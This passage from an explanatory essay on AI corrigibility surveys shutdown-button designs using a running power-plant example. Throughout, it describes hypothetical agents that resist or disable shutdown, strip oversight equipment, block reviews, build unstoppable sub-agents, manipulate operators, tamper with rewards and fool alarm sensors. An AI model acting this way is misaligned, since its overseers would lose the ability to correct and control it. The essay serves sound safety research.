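q × 20 + (1 − q) × 20 − 1 = 19

whatever q is. The compensation makes a press and no press equally good for the AI. It follows that a working button and a broken one are equally good too, and the cost of the repair settles the matter. The same sum applies to a successor. One that ignores the button is worth as much as one that obeys it, and the obedient one loses if it costs any more to build. Utility indifference therefore gives the agent no reason to meet either demand.

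Holtman disputes part of this, arguing that Soares and colleagues reached their pessimistic conclusion about a similar design partly because their model puts the agent's utility function outside the world, where nothing can alter it. If the function is part of the world, the agent has to consider what a successor with a damaged function would do, and Holtman proves that his agent then has an incentive to protect its shutdown goal.

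In the valve example, the compensation subtracts the 4 points that a proper shutdown would earn, on the assumption that the successor will collect them. A successor with a scrambled shutdown goal does not close the valves and earns nothing, so the total after a press is 10 + 6 + 0 = 16. The agent loses 4 points if the button is pressed, so it has a reason to keep the goal intact. But if the valves rust solid, no successor could earn the 4 points. V_S falls to 0, the compensation rises to 10, and the total is 20 again. The agent therefore protects the shutdown goal, but not the equipment needed to shut down or the button that starts the shutdown.

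An agent with an incentive to protect its rule will still give it up for a large enough reward. In one of Holtman's simulations, a creature offers the agent extra petrol cars to delete its compensation term. The agent refuses 4 cars and accepts 6, and its successor then lobbies against the button. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the agent refuses until the offer reaches 5,006 cars. An AI that plans under do(cap = 10) doesn't have even this limited incentive to protect the rule, because no part of its score depends on how well it would follow a later cap.

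### When the parts are worth more elsewhere

An agent that doesn't care whether its button works might leave it alone, but it takes little to change that, as Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. He analyses a game between a person and an AI that is unsure what the person values and learns from the person's instructions. The AI's reward function has a sign error in one case out of ten and is otherwise correct. In 5% of games, the error coincides with an unlucky value of the person's preferences, and the route the faulty AI prefers loses the person 50 points, while no other outcome is worth more than 2.

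The programmers have made the AI obey any shutdown order it receives in a state that has a button. When it shuts down, they also give it a reward equal to what it expected to earn by carrying on from there. But the AI can take a detour that avoids the button. If the detour leaves it slightly worse off than the direct route, a faulty AI goes to the button state and obeys the order. The person can then earn 1 point whenever the AI works properly and lose nothing when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. If the detour leaves the AI slightly better off, a faulty AI always takes it. The person then loses 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 points on average from disasters, which is more than they can earn in all the other cases together.

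Carey thinks a slight gain is as realistic as a slight cost, because the button's physical or computational resources may be useful for something else. The same is true in "Strip", where the compensation offsets what the AI would lose from a press but doesn't stop it from benefiting from the button's parts.

Carey also considers giving the AI as much reward for shutting down as it could get by any route that avoids shutdown, including the detour. The AI would then be indifferent between shutting down and avoiding shutdown, so nothing would determine which it does. The programmers could let the person break ties, but ties would arise wherever the AI's choice affects the chance of shutdown. The AI would defer to the person at all those points, which undermines the purpose of letting it act by itself.

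Holtman found the same sharp threshold in his car factory. At the third step, the agent can press its own button or permanently disable it. When either action reduced that step's output by 1%, the agent left the button alone. When output stayed the same, it was indifferent between pressing the button, disabling it and carrying on. When output rose by 1%, it always pressed or disabled the button. Holtman concludes that designers must ensure that interfering with the button reduces the agent's output. He expects this to be fairly easy if they build the button so that disabling it takes substantial resources.

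*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) has a parallel result about agents that can rewrite their own code. It compares three such agents. The first judges the future by whatever utility function it will have by then, so it gives itself a function that assigns the highest score to everything. The second anticipates the effects of a rewrite and judges them by its present function, so it avoids changes that would make its successor do worse. The third, called ignorant, plans as if its present policy will stay in charge whatever it does to itself. Self-modification makes no difference to the value this agent calculates, so its best policy may or may not rewrite itself at any step.

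The ignorant agent treats its own code much as the plant's AI treats the review office. It isn't trying to change the code, but it would benefit from a change that happened to free some memory. The gridworld agent that drank the whisky similarly failed to account for damage to itself.

### Making damage unprofitable

Holtman accepts that his agents might consume their own terminals, and he proposes several measures against it. The simplest is to give the agent materials that are easier to get. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* suggests putting the terminal far from the paperclip factory and keeping a steady supply of spare parts and scrap metal closer by. The agent plans in a model built by its learning system, so designers can't write these facts into the model directly. They have to arrange them in the real world and rely on the system to learn them.

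In the plant, suppose the office's parts add 3 to the AI's score and removing them subtracts 2, so "strip" has a net gain of 1. If the office is far enough away that removing them subtracts 4, "strip" scores 19 and loses to "work". A nearby store of parts is less certain to protect the office. If the AI needs only one set and fetching it from the store subtracts 0.5, it has no use for the office's set. If it can use every part it finds, it empties the store and then strips the office as well. The supply therefore has to exceed anything the AI could want, which is easier to arrange for scrap metal than for land or electricity.

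Cheap materials don't help against an agent that wants to feed false numbers into its own computer. Holtman's cap on the reward limits what such an agent can gain. If M is the most it can earn in one step, its total gain from tampering is at most

B = M + γM + γ²M + ... = M / (1 − γ)

With his example of M = 5,000 clips and a discount factor of 0.9, B is 50,000 clips.

Holtman's alarm sensors create guarded zones around the clip counter and the computer. The reward function subtracts β × B for every step in which an alarm sounds, where B is the most the agent could gain by tampering. If β = 200 and the agent finds a way to tamper that has a 99% chance of escaping detection, the expected penalty is 0.01 × 200B = 2B, twice the maximum gain. Holtman suggests a similar zone around the hardware that receives messages from the stop button.

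A penalty of 200B deters an agent from tampering for a gain of B only if the agent itself puts the chance of detection above 0.5%. If it estimates 0.1%, the expected penalty is 0.2B, and tampering can still gain up to 0.8B. The estimate may also be wrong. Holtman imagines an agent that paints pink polka dots on a robot and drives it into the building that houses the agent's computer. The learning system has never seen such a robot and predicts only a 0.027% chance per step that it will set off the alarm. With a penalty of 200B, the expected penalty is about 0.054B per step. In reality the alarm might well sound, but by then the robot would already be inside.

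A higher penalty covers smaller risks, but the agent would then divert production into building defences around the zones, which is wasteful and could endanger people who walk past. Holtman instead proposes a trap, in which designers put a button inside a third guarded zone and offer a reward larger than B for pressing it. The penalty for setting off this zone's alarm exceeds that reward but is smaller than the penalties for the other zones. An agent that finds an easy way to fool the sensors will go for the button first, and pressing it shuts the agent down. The agent has no reason to disable the shutdown mechanism beforehand, because the mechanism doesn't exist in the world it uses for planning.

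Soares and colleagues would probably object to this. They compare penalizing manipulation to fitting a cooling element into a toaster that burns the bread. The comparison suits an agent that could gain B by reaching its own computer. The objection is weaker when the agent wants a terminal only as scrap, because that motive is weak and the designers can often remove it by keeping the terminal far away and providing cheap materials.

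More seriously, none of these measures rewards upkeep, and guarded zones can even discourage it. Suppose a zone around the review office carries a penalty of 5. "Strip" falls from 21 to 16, below "work", but if the AI's repair robot has to enter the office, "maintain" also falls, from 19 to 14. In Holtman's formula, the penalty applies whenever the alarm sounds, no matter who set it off. A human repair crew would therefore trigger it too, giving the AI a reason to keep the crew out. Operators could switch the alarm off during authorised visits, but they would then have to protect the switch. And if an alarm sensor fails and wrongly indicates that all is well, the AI loses nothing, so it has no reason to report the fault.

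### Giving the agent a reason to repair

Holtman does have one measure that produces maintenance. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* describes a version of its car factory in which a fault at step 10 will destroy the agent's ability to build electric cars, unless the agent gives up one car at step 3 to prevent it. People will ask for electric cars after step 6. An agent without the compensation term foresees the request and prevents the fault, but it also lobbies to delay the request. An agent with the compensation term won't give up the one car, so it builds electric cars for three steps after the request and then stands idle.

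Holtman corrects this with a penalty inside the normal reward function. At every step, the agent calculates how much an agent with the electric-car goal could earn from the present state. If the answer is below 5, the agent loses 10,000 points. The agent then does the maintenance, and it still doesn't lobby, because the penalty doesn't depend on when people make their request. Holtman adds a sixth criterion, that an agent should maintain the sensors and actuators it will need for a minimally successful shutdown. He later extended the idea to a list of possible future goals, with a penalty for losing the ability to pursue any of them.

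This refutes the claim that a fixed-specification agent can never have a reason to maintain anything for later use, because its present specification can require the maintenance. However, Holtman's penalty covers the equipment for carrying out a new goal but not the machinery for delivering one. It measures what an agent could achieve if the electric-car goal were already in force, so the result would be the same even if the terminal were destroyed.

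Designers could add a term that penalises the AI whenever the terminal fails a test. The AI would then have a reason to make the terminal pass, but forging a result might be easier than repairing the terminal. A similar term for the human reviewers could undo the original remedy. If the AI's score depends on whether the reviewers are alert, well informed and properly consulted, its actions can again affect its score through the reviewers, so it gains by influencing them.

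Holtman also suggests a way to make neglect less dangerous that does not require the AI to value the link to its operators. A remote operations centre regularly sends the AI a signed message permitting it to keep pursuing its normal goal, and the AI's computer treats a missing message as a press of the stop button. A severed link therefore stops the AI, whereas with an ordinary link it would keep running under an old instruction. To get round this, the AI would have to forge the signature or steal the key, and both would take a lot of resources.

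In the plant, "strip" would still score 21 in the AI's model, which does not include the shutdown, but in reality the messages would cease and the plant would shut down after the first period. The operators would notice at once and could repair the link. However, every ordinary fault would also shut the plant down, which may be tolerable for a car factory but not for a hospital's power supply. The messages also show only that the centre is still sending them. If the centre's reviewers have stopped receiving accurate reports, the centre keeps sending permission and the AI keeps working.

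### Helpers and successors without a channel

Other agents are harder to cover than equipment because they keep acting after the original agent has stopped. Holtman simulated a factory whose agent can build a second petrol-car line under the control of a sub-agent. The agent can choose a sub-agent that obeys a stop signal or one that ignores it, at the same cost. The agent with the compensation term was indifferent between them. If the obedient version had cost even slightly more, the agent would presumably have chosen the one that ignores the signal.

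The maintenance penalty fixed this case. After people turn against petrol cars, each one counts as −2 points, so an agent with the new goal would lose 20 points a step from an unstoppable line that makes 10 cars a step. Its prospects would then fall below the threshold of 5, and the penalty would apply. The agent therefore built only the line it could stop.

The fix fails for a sub-agent that makes only petrol engines. The new goal counts finished cars, so an engine line that people can't stop doesn't count against the agent or trigger the penalty. A designer could add a penalty for any sub-agent that people can't stop, but would then have to define "sub-agent" and "stop". Holtman imagines the agent subsidising a hobby club whose members enjoy building petrol engines for its cars. When people press the button, the agent will presumably end the subsidy, but it isn't clear whether it should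 also disband the club or prevent the members from starting another with their own money.

Holtman's main reply is that a capable agent will usually want helpers it can control. It can't predict exactly which tasks it will need done, so a helper it can stop and reassign is worth more than one it can't. This seems right, and fixing the specification doesn't weaken it, since the AI still faces uncertainty about supplies, breakdowns and the weather. But the reviewers get no control of their own over these helpers. If people send the AI a new specification, it can pass on new orders, but if they stop it with a safety interlock that makes it do nothing from then on, nobody is left to give the helpers new orders.

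Holtman also suggests that society could ensure that components with a built-in stop function are always the cheapest on the market. An AI that considers cost would then have a reason to choose them, as long as it buys its components rather than making them. But competition can give an AI a reason to leave out the stop function. Holtman mentions game-theoretic arguments that an agent can sometimes win by creating a sub-agent that nobody can stop.

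In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman claims that his agent satisfies all five original criteria and his own sixth, under stated conditions. For the criterion about other agents, he assumes the natural preference for controllable helpers will be enough. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes the general problem of stopping every possible sub-agent in an emergency as still unsolved. The safety interlock that limits an agent's expected reward gives some protection, because the expected reward includes whatever its sub-agents will contribute. If the agent and its sub-agents together look too powerful in advance, the interlock stops the main agent before it can finish the first sub-agent. But if the total crosses the limit only after a sub-agent is running, the interlock stops only the main agent, and the sub-agent keeps running.

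## Designs that give the agent a reason to care about the specification

An AI that plans under do(cap = 10) neglects the reviewers and their equipment because no later cap can affect its score. Other designs make the score depend on later specifications or on the people who write them. This gives the AI a reason to protect something, but in some of these designs it protects the wrong thing.

The plant example can show the differences if its reviewers are undecided. Suppose there is a 50% chance they will cut the cap from 10 to 4 for the second period, and the worn link will last long enough to deliver their decision. A period in which the plant exceeds its cap scores −50. The AI also has a new plan, "block", which runs the plant as usual and spends 1 to prevent the review.

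### Guarding the specification now in force

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter this problem, in 2007, when he designed agents that could rewrite any part of their own code, including their reward function. His solution was to have the agent judge simulated futures by its current reward function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that this principle allows two very different kinds of agent.

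An agent whose goal changes may undo its own earlier work. This is called time inconsistency (TI). A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if its reward function will never change, as Holtman's ITC does. A *TI-considering* agent correctly predicts that its later actions will follow whatever reward function is in force then, but still judges the results by its present one.

In the plant, a TI-considering agent expects to make 10 units in the second period if the cap stays the same and 4 if the reviewers cut it. "Work" scores 10 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 17 and "block" scores 10 + 10 − 1 = 19, so the agent blocks the review. Under do(cap = 10), "work" scores 20 and "block" scores 19, so the AI leaves the review alone. For the TI-considering agent, blocking scores higher whenever the chance of a cut multiplied by its size (here 0.5 × 6 = 3) exceeds the penalty for blocking (here 1).

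This agent doesn't want a higher cap either. If "persuade" worked, the plant would then make 30 units, which exceeds the cap the agent is using to judge the plan. The agent would therefore resist its authors whether they wanted to raise the cap or lower it.

*Reward Tampering* illustrates this with a small grid that contains rocks, diamonds and a user. The designers want the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area, but its first reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent passes by. The agent can also change the rewards itself by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary reward-maximising agent uses the tiles to make rocks and diamonds equally valuable and collects both. The TI-considering agent avoids the user and the tiles and keeps collecting rocks. The TI-ignoring agent doesn't touch the tiles or avoid the user, and ends up collecting diamonds.

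The TI-considering agent makes sense when the threat is an accident. If a corrupted message has a 50% chance of changing the cap to 4, the designers would want the AI to spend 1 unit on preventing it. But the agent makes the same calculation whether the new cap comes from a faulty cable or a proper review. *Reward Tampering* says the choice between the two agents depends on whether protection from accidents matters more than the user's ability to make changes. For a specification that people expect to revise, the protection hardly seems worth the loss. The agent also doesn't look after the link that delivers changes, since dismantling it is an effective way to keep the present cap.

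The analysis also assumes that the reward function affects only the agent's own choices. If outsiders can read the function, the agent may change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. A TI-considering agent may also change the function to see how the user reacts, if the reaction would reveal something useful.

### Preparing for more than one instruction

Designers can make an AI take later instructions seriously by scoring each plan several times, with a different instruction set by hand each time. Carey and Everitt call this *causal indifference* and credit it to a 2016 proposal by the researcher Jessica Taylor. In their version, people either ask the AI to shut down (H = 0) or let it continue (H = 1). The AI chooses the plan π that maximises

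E[R_N | do(H = 1), π] + E[R_S | do(H = 0), π]

R_N is the reward for the normal task. R_S subtracts a large amount if the AI, or any agent it has created, fails to shut down. Both terms always count in full, so the AI can't gain by making one instruction more likely than the other, but it loses heavily if its plan leaves it unable to obey. Utility indifference doesn't impose this penalty, because it lets the AI plan its first steps as if no shutdown request could come.

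Suppose the plant needs a new controller for the second period. An adjustable controller can make any amount, while a fixed one always makes 10 units and costs 1 less. Under do(cap = 10), the fixed controller scores 21 and the adjustable one 20. If the designers average the scores under do(cap = 10) and do(cap = 4), the adjustable controller scores (20 + 14)/2 = 17. The fixed one scores 21 under the first cap and 10 − 50 + 1 = −39 under the second, an average of −9, so the AI buys the adjustable controller. Under causal indifference, the AI therefore no longer neglects its successors or the equipment needed to obey.

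"Strip" still gains 1 under either cap, so it averages 18 and beats "work" at 17. In the edited models, the second cap takes effect whether or not the link exists.

The result changes if the designers set the reviewers' decision instead of the signal that reaches the AI. The AI then needs the link to find out which cap to obey. Without it, the AI would have to make 4 units to be safe, so "strip" scores 10 + 4 + 1 = 15 whatever the decision. If the link will fail without repairs, doing nothing scores 14. "Maintain" scores 19 or 13, an average of 16, so it ranks first.

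A reply to *a shutdown problem proposal* makes a similar argument about a shutdown button. A critic expected the AI to leave the signal wire out of any copies it made of itself. The reply was that the AI would have a reason to read the button accurately, because misreading it would set back its goals.

The AI has a reason to preserve what lies between the intervention and its own actions, but not what lies before the intervention. Moving the intervention further back, for instance to the reports that the reviewers read, would give the AI a reason to preserve their deliberation too. But it would also give the AI a reason to influence that deliberation, because the AI does best if the reviewers choose the cap that allows it the highest score. By contrast, the AI does best when the link delivers the decision correctly, whatever the decision is.

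Carey and Everitt give an example in which causal indifference fails because of what comes before the intervention. A person is equally likely to want the AI to stop or to continue. Manipulating the person earns the AI a small extra reward, but as a side effect, the person sometimes doesn't ask for a shutdown they want. The AI manipulates the person to get the reward, then obeys whatever instruction it receives. The person's average payoff is −1/4, compared with 0 if the AI had shut down. The AI wasn't trying to change the instruction, but it had no reason to avoid corrupting it.

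The Alignment Forum post *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* attributes the faults of such designs to the AI's odd beliefs about how the button relates to what people intend. Its author would prefer a method that doesn't rely on a causal intervention, but was unsure whether one exists.

### Subagents and incomplete preferences

*A shutdown problem proposal*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, splits the AI into two planners. One pursues the normal goal and plans as if nobody will press the shutdown button. The other pursues a shutdown goal and plans as if somebody will. Unless both agree on an action, the AI takes a default one, such as doing nothing.

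Each planner expects the button to end up in the state it plans for, so it is willing to hand over control if the button ends up in the other state. Before then, the veto protects the option of shutting down. In the plant, a planner certain of a cap of 4 would veto both the fixed controller and a successor that ignored the lower cap, because −39 is worse than doing nothing.

The veto does not protect the button. In reply to a question, the post's defenders agree that the shutdown planner wouldn't object to removing the button, since it expects a press whatever happens to the button. They can only hope that the other planner won't bother to remove a button it expects nobody to press. The proposal doesn't try to make the AI maintain the button or protect the people who operate it, so the AI wouldn't much care if it killed them as a side effect.

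The split also makes the AI less capable. It would bet heavily that the button's state has nothing to do with whether a person presses it, and so lose money to anyone with more accurate beliefs. The shutdown planner might also veto a good long-term investment because it is certain that the AI will stop before the investment pays off. The proposal's defenders reply that this depends on how the designers write the shutdown goal. The designers also need to avoid a goal that doing nothing completely satisfies, because the shutdown planner could then veto everything.

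Commenters also disagree about whether Holtman's compensation term keeps an agent from building successors that resist shutdown. One who thinks it does cites Holtman's simulations, but in those the maintenance penalty kept the agent from building such successors.

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems that suggest why such designs are difficult. Agents that satisfy some fairly innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent a press of the shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so. A forum post with the same main title proposes dropping the usual assumption that an agent can rank any two outcomes. The proposed agents have no preference between runs of different lengths, but they can still prefer one run to another of the same length.

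An agent that compares only runs of equal length has less reason to try to control when it shuts down, but no more reason to repair its stop button. In the example of the plant with the broken stop button, repairing the button lowers the score by 1. If the run lasts one period, the plant scores 9 with the repair and 10 without it. If the run lasts two periods, the scores are 19 and 20. The repair is worse at either length, so the agent will not make it.

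### Using the specification that would have come anyway

Causal indifference leaves designers to choose which instructions to set and how much weight to give them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, base the choice on a forecast of what would happen if the AI took some default action. Their method protects what they call *delicate* parts of the world. A part is delicate if designers find it hard to say what state it should be in and if an agent with a motive to change it could easily do harm. Examples include people's political beliefs and the hardware that implements a reward function.

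Write Z for the delicate part, a for an action and ā for the default action. The *path-specific objective* scores a by

U(a, Z_ā)

where Z_ā is the value that Z would have taken under the default. The action's other effects count as usual, but any effect that runs through Z does not.

In the plant, Z is the cap and the default is "work". Under "work", the second cap will be 10 or 4 with equal odds, and the AI uses those odds to score every plan. "Work" scores 10 + 7 = 17, "block" scores 16 and "persuade" scores 7. The AI so has no reason to influence the review, but it can prepare for a likely cut, which an AI that plans under do(cap = 10) can't do. Farquhar and colleagues treat a fixed value as a rough substitute for the forecast, suitable when people expect the delicate part to change very little.

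| How the AI scores the second period | Work | Block | Strip | Maintain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do(cap = 10) | 20 | 19 | 21 | 19 |
| TI-considering | 17 | 19 | 21 | 16 |
| Average over do(cap = 10) and do(cap = 4) | 17 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| Cap forecast under "work" | 17 | 16 | 18 | 16 |

The last two rows agree only because the weights happen to match the forecast. "Strip" ranks first in every row, and its lead over "work" is largest, at 4, for the TI-considering agent.

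*Reward Tampering* describes a related agent that uses the reward function people would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. The drawback is that the agent may ignore a real update. If the plant's AI does something alarming and the reviewers respond by cutting the cap, the AI may disregard the cut because the harmless policy would never have done what alarmed them.

Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent with a path-specific objective may still change the delicate part systematically, as a side effect. The method is safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that actions not intended to change it are unlikely to do harm. They compare something both delicate and stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet.

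In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the designers fix the person's position in the model, pushing achieves nothing, so the agent goes the long way. When Farquhar and colleagues make 10% of the agent's actions random, it sometimes pushes the person in by accident and then takes the short way. They consider this a sensible response to changed circumstances. The objective also gives the agent no reason to help the person out of the river.

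Their second experiment simulates a content recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users grow more interested in whatever they see, and those who get good recommendations visit more often. Farquhar and colleagues treat the users' preferences as delicate but allow the recommender to build loyalty. Over 100 runs, path-specific objectives reduced the drift in preferences but didn't stop it. Accuracy fell only slightly, and training took less than 15% longer. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, and an accurate one causes more because it keeps showing people the same topics.

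Farquhar and colleagues think stability is more plausible for systems that people can isolate, or that already withstand pressure from many sides. They regard stability as a matter of degree, and think people have to establish it by observation. The plant's review office is not stable in this sense if ordinary work, such as salvaging parts or laying pipes, can disable it.

### Making people's control a requirement

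Carey and Everitt define the control they want people to have and require the AI to provide it, instead of relying on indifference to keep people in control. In their model, the AI acts, people decide whether to ask for a shutdown, and the AI responds. U is the value of the outcome to the people, with 0 as a neutral level. An AI is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions.

*Obedience* means that a request always leads to a shutdown of the AI and every agent it has created:

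P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

where S = 0 means that they have all shut down.

*Vigilance* is a condition on the people, which the AI has to bring about. They must ask for a shutdown whenever the information they have, i, makes stopping the AI better on average than letting it carry on:

if E[U | i] < E[U_{S=0} | i], then H = 0

Here U_{S=0} is the value of the outcome if the AI shuts down. Vigilant people may also ask for a shutdown when they don't need one.

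*Caution* means that shutting the AI down would leave people no worse off than the neutral level on average:

E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0

Without this condition, an AI could make itself so indispensable that even vigilant people would never want to stop it.

Together the conditions guarantee that people do at least as well as the neutral level on average. The proof divides the situations by what people know. If stopping the AI is better, vigilant people ask for a shutdown and an obedient AI complies, so they get the value of a shutdown. Otherwise, letting it carry on is at least as good as stopping it. Averaging over all situations gives

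E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0

where the last step follows from caution.

Suppose that running the plant is worth 6 to its neighbours in half of all cases and −10 in the other half, and stopping it is worth 0. If reviewers get accurate reports and the AI obeys them, the average value is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3. If reassuring reports cause reviewers to miss a share m of the bad cases, the average is 3 − 5m, which is negative once m exceeds 0.6. If the bad cases are worth −1,000, missing just 1% of them reduces the average to −2. Carey and Everitt require certainty because any lapse in vigilance or obedience would be disastrous for people under some set of values they might hold.

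These conditions cover several kinds of neglect that the indifference methods leave out. A broken button violates obedience even if nobody is about to press it, because the condition covers what would happen if someone did. An AI that wants to keep running may also have a reason to report honestly. Without reports, running the plant is worth −2 on average, so vigilant reviewers would stop it every time. With reports, they stop it only half the time. But if the bad cases were worth −4, the average without reports would be 1, and vigilant reviewers could let the plant run without ever learning which cases were bad, which would remove the AI's incentive to report.

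The conditions also allow manipulation unrelated to shutdown. Carey and Everitt imagine an AI that cures cancer and manipulates people into giving it more computing power. Vigilant people may let it continue because the cure outweighs the harm.

The main difficulty is what the AI would have to know. Carey and Everitt offer an algorithm that maximises the task reward subject to the three conditions. To check vigilance, the plant's AI would have to predict what the reviewers will know under each plan, how good or bad the outcome will be for people given that information, and whether the reviewers will then ask for a shutdown. The second prediction requires the people's true utility function. Designers who had that function could tell the AI to maximise it and would have much less need of a shutdown button. Even obedience requires a definition of shutdown, which is hard to give for an AI that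 runs an electricity network or has delegated work to others.

Carey and Everitt suggest approximations that don't need full knowledge of human values. AI advisers could debate a plan's merits in front of the overseers, the agent could learn to explain the consequences of its plans, and researchers could inspect its internal workings for signs of lying. Designers could favour actions with small or reversible effects for caution. They expect some of these methods to fall short, because vigilance has to hold with probability one.

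*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* also makes people's control part of what the AI pursues, but doesn't require the AI to calculate people's true utility. It gives the AI separate goals for deferring to people, preserving their access to the off-switch and telling the truth, and ranks them above the task. These goals give the AI the missing reason to maintain the switch. Designers still have to define access and truthfulness well enough that the AI can't find an easier way to satisfy the definitions than doing what they intended. A test of the plant's terminal would face the same problem.

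### Treating instructions as evidence

In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, the AI tries to maximise a person's utility but doesn't know what it is. The person's instructions are evidence about that utility, so the AI has a reason to want accurate instructions.

Suppose people want the plant to make at most 10 units in the second period, or at most 4, and the AI thinks these are equally likely. Exceeding the true limit scores −50. If the AI hears nothing from the reviewers, it makes 4 units to be safe and scores 4. If the link works and the reviewers give the right limit, the AI's expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. A working link therefore adds 3 to the expected score, and repairing it subtracts 1, so the AI repairs it. Competent, well-informed reviewers are valuable to the AI for the same reason. None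 of the indifference methods gives the AI this reason to look after the reviewers themselves.

The motive weakens as the AI becomes more confident. If it thinks there is only a 1% chance that people want the lower limit, making 10 units without asking has an expected score of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 50 = 9.4. Hearing from the reviewers first raises this to 9.94. The link now adds only 0.54 to the expected score, less than repairing it would subtract, so the AI lets it fail. That does little harm if the AI's confidence is justified, but if it isn't, people lose the link when they most need it.

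An AI can be wrongly confident in a way that no instruction will correct. In Carey's game with the sign error, the faulty AI believes that its preferred route is worth at least 2 to the person whatever their preferences, while a shutdown is worth 0. An order to shut down therefore cannot change its decision, and it ignores the order unless its programmers have hard-coded obedience. Carey argues that the theorems in favour of value learning rule out by assumption the kind of error that a shutdown button is meant to correct.

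An AI that wants information may also get it by unacceptable means. *Reward Tampering* mentions an agent that forcibly interrogates its user. Carey and Everitt describe an AI that manipulates an operator and then corrects for the distortion. The operator wants one of three actions, and manipulation shifts their answer in a way the AI thinks it understands. Because manipulation brings a small benefit, the AI manipulates the operator, infers the action they want from the distorted answer, and expects to score slightly more than 2/3. If the answer shifts differently than the AI expected, it scores −2/3. An AI that leaves the operator alone and does what they ask scores 2/3 in either case.

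The AI can't learn from its own experience how instructions relate to people's true preferences, because it never observes those preferences. Its designers have to specify the relationship, and *Reward Tampering* warns that the usual assumption that people are roughly rational doesn't account for instructions the AI has tampered with. More broadly, the forum post *The Shutdown Problem* argues that a fully aligned AI would shut down whenever people wanted it to, but that researchers may not manage to build one and, without a much better understanding of how models work inside, would struggle to tell whether they had.

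*Reward Tampering* suggests combining a learning agent with a TI-ignoring one. The combined agent learns from people's instructions what they want, but plans as if its method of learning will never change. It would value informative instructions, and wouldn't resist if people replaced a learning method that was causing trouble, even with one that simply adopts the latest instruction. In the plant, the AI would then have a reason to maintain the link that carries the reviewers' instructions. It would have no such reason to maintain a separate link that people need to replace the learning method, and could gain by stripping that link for parts.

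## Whether a learned model can predict the world under the intervention

To score plans under do(S = s₀), an AI has to predict what each plan would lead to if the specification stayed the same whatever the AI did. This has been easy in the plant so far because the cap only limits output and sets the score. The designers can calculate every score with a cap of 10, and the AI only has to learn how its actions affect production.

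Real caps also affect other people. A supplier may deliver less if it hears that output will fall, and staff may leave. The AI's model has to predict how these people would behave if the cap stayed at 10 even after a plan that would normally get it changed. The AI may never have seen this happen.

### Two explanations of one record

Suppose the plant has a long record of the reviewers' decisions and the supplier's deliveries. In this invented example, the reviewers kept the cap at 10 in half of all periods. The supplier made full deliveries in 84% of those periods and 36% of the others.

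One explanation is that the supplier reacts to the cap. If so, fixing the cap at 10 would bring full deliveries 84% of the time.

Another is that the supplier ignores the cap, but both it and the reviewers react to news about pollution, which is calm half the time. When the news is calm, the reviewers keep the cap 90% of the time and the supplier delivers in full 90% of the time. When it is bad, these figures are 10% and 30%. This produces exactly the same record:

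cap kept: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84

cap changed: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36

But fixing the cap would not make the news calmer, so full deliveries would happen only 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% of the time.

The difference can change the AI's choice. Suppose the plant makes 10 units after a full delivery and nothing otherwise, while a plan that uses up old stock makes 7 units for certain. Relying on the supplier is worth 8.4 units under the first explanation and 6 under the second. A longer record of the same kind wouldn't help, because both explanations predict it equally well. If the AI also had a record of the news, it could work out the delivery rate separately for calm and bad periods and weight each rate by how often those periods occur.

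*Causal reinforcement learning* studies what an agent can learn from records like these. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a graphical test for learning from recorded data when there may be hidden common causes. It also covers agents that learn first from records and then from their own experiments. In the plant, setting the cap by hand is the experiment that would settle the matter.

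Even an AI that correctly predicts every effect of its own actions may not be able to predict what happens under such an intervention. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure also affects the outcome, and the question is which treatment the AI would prefer for patients whose blood pressure a second drug has fixed. They construct two models that agree exactly on what each treatment does to blood pressure and health in ordinary patients. The average outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 1, follow from their equations:

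| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, both models | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Blood pressure fixed, first model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Blood pressure fixed, second model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Bellot and his co-authors consider an observer who tries to predict the AI, but an AI that tries to predict the world faces the same ambiguity.

The record still limits the possibilities, and their main theorem shows that it limits them more when the fixed value is more common in the data. For example, "persuade" leaves the cap at 10 in 20% of cases, and the record shows that the plant makes 10 units in those cases. In the other 80%, if we assume nothing about how the plant works, it might have made anything from 0 to 10 units under that cap. The plan's second-period output under a cap of 10 therefore averages between 0.2 × 10 = 2 and 10 units. Even 10 is well below the 20 that "work" earns over both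 periods, so the AI can reject "persuade" without knowing any more about causes. It couldn't rank two closely matched plans this way. The range is also widest for the plans that are most likely to change the specification.

### Making the missing cases happen

Randomly erasing some of an oracle's answers supplies the missing training cases. Armstrong and O'Rourke plotted their oracle's error against the number of erased episodes, so their graph doesn't show how many questions the training would take. If 1% of answers are erased, collecting 2,000 training cases takes 200,000 questions, or about five and a half years at 100 questions a day. Erasing 10% would cut the time to 200 days, but users would lose one answer in ten.

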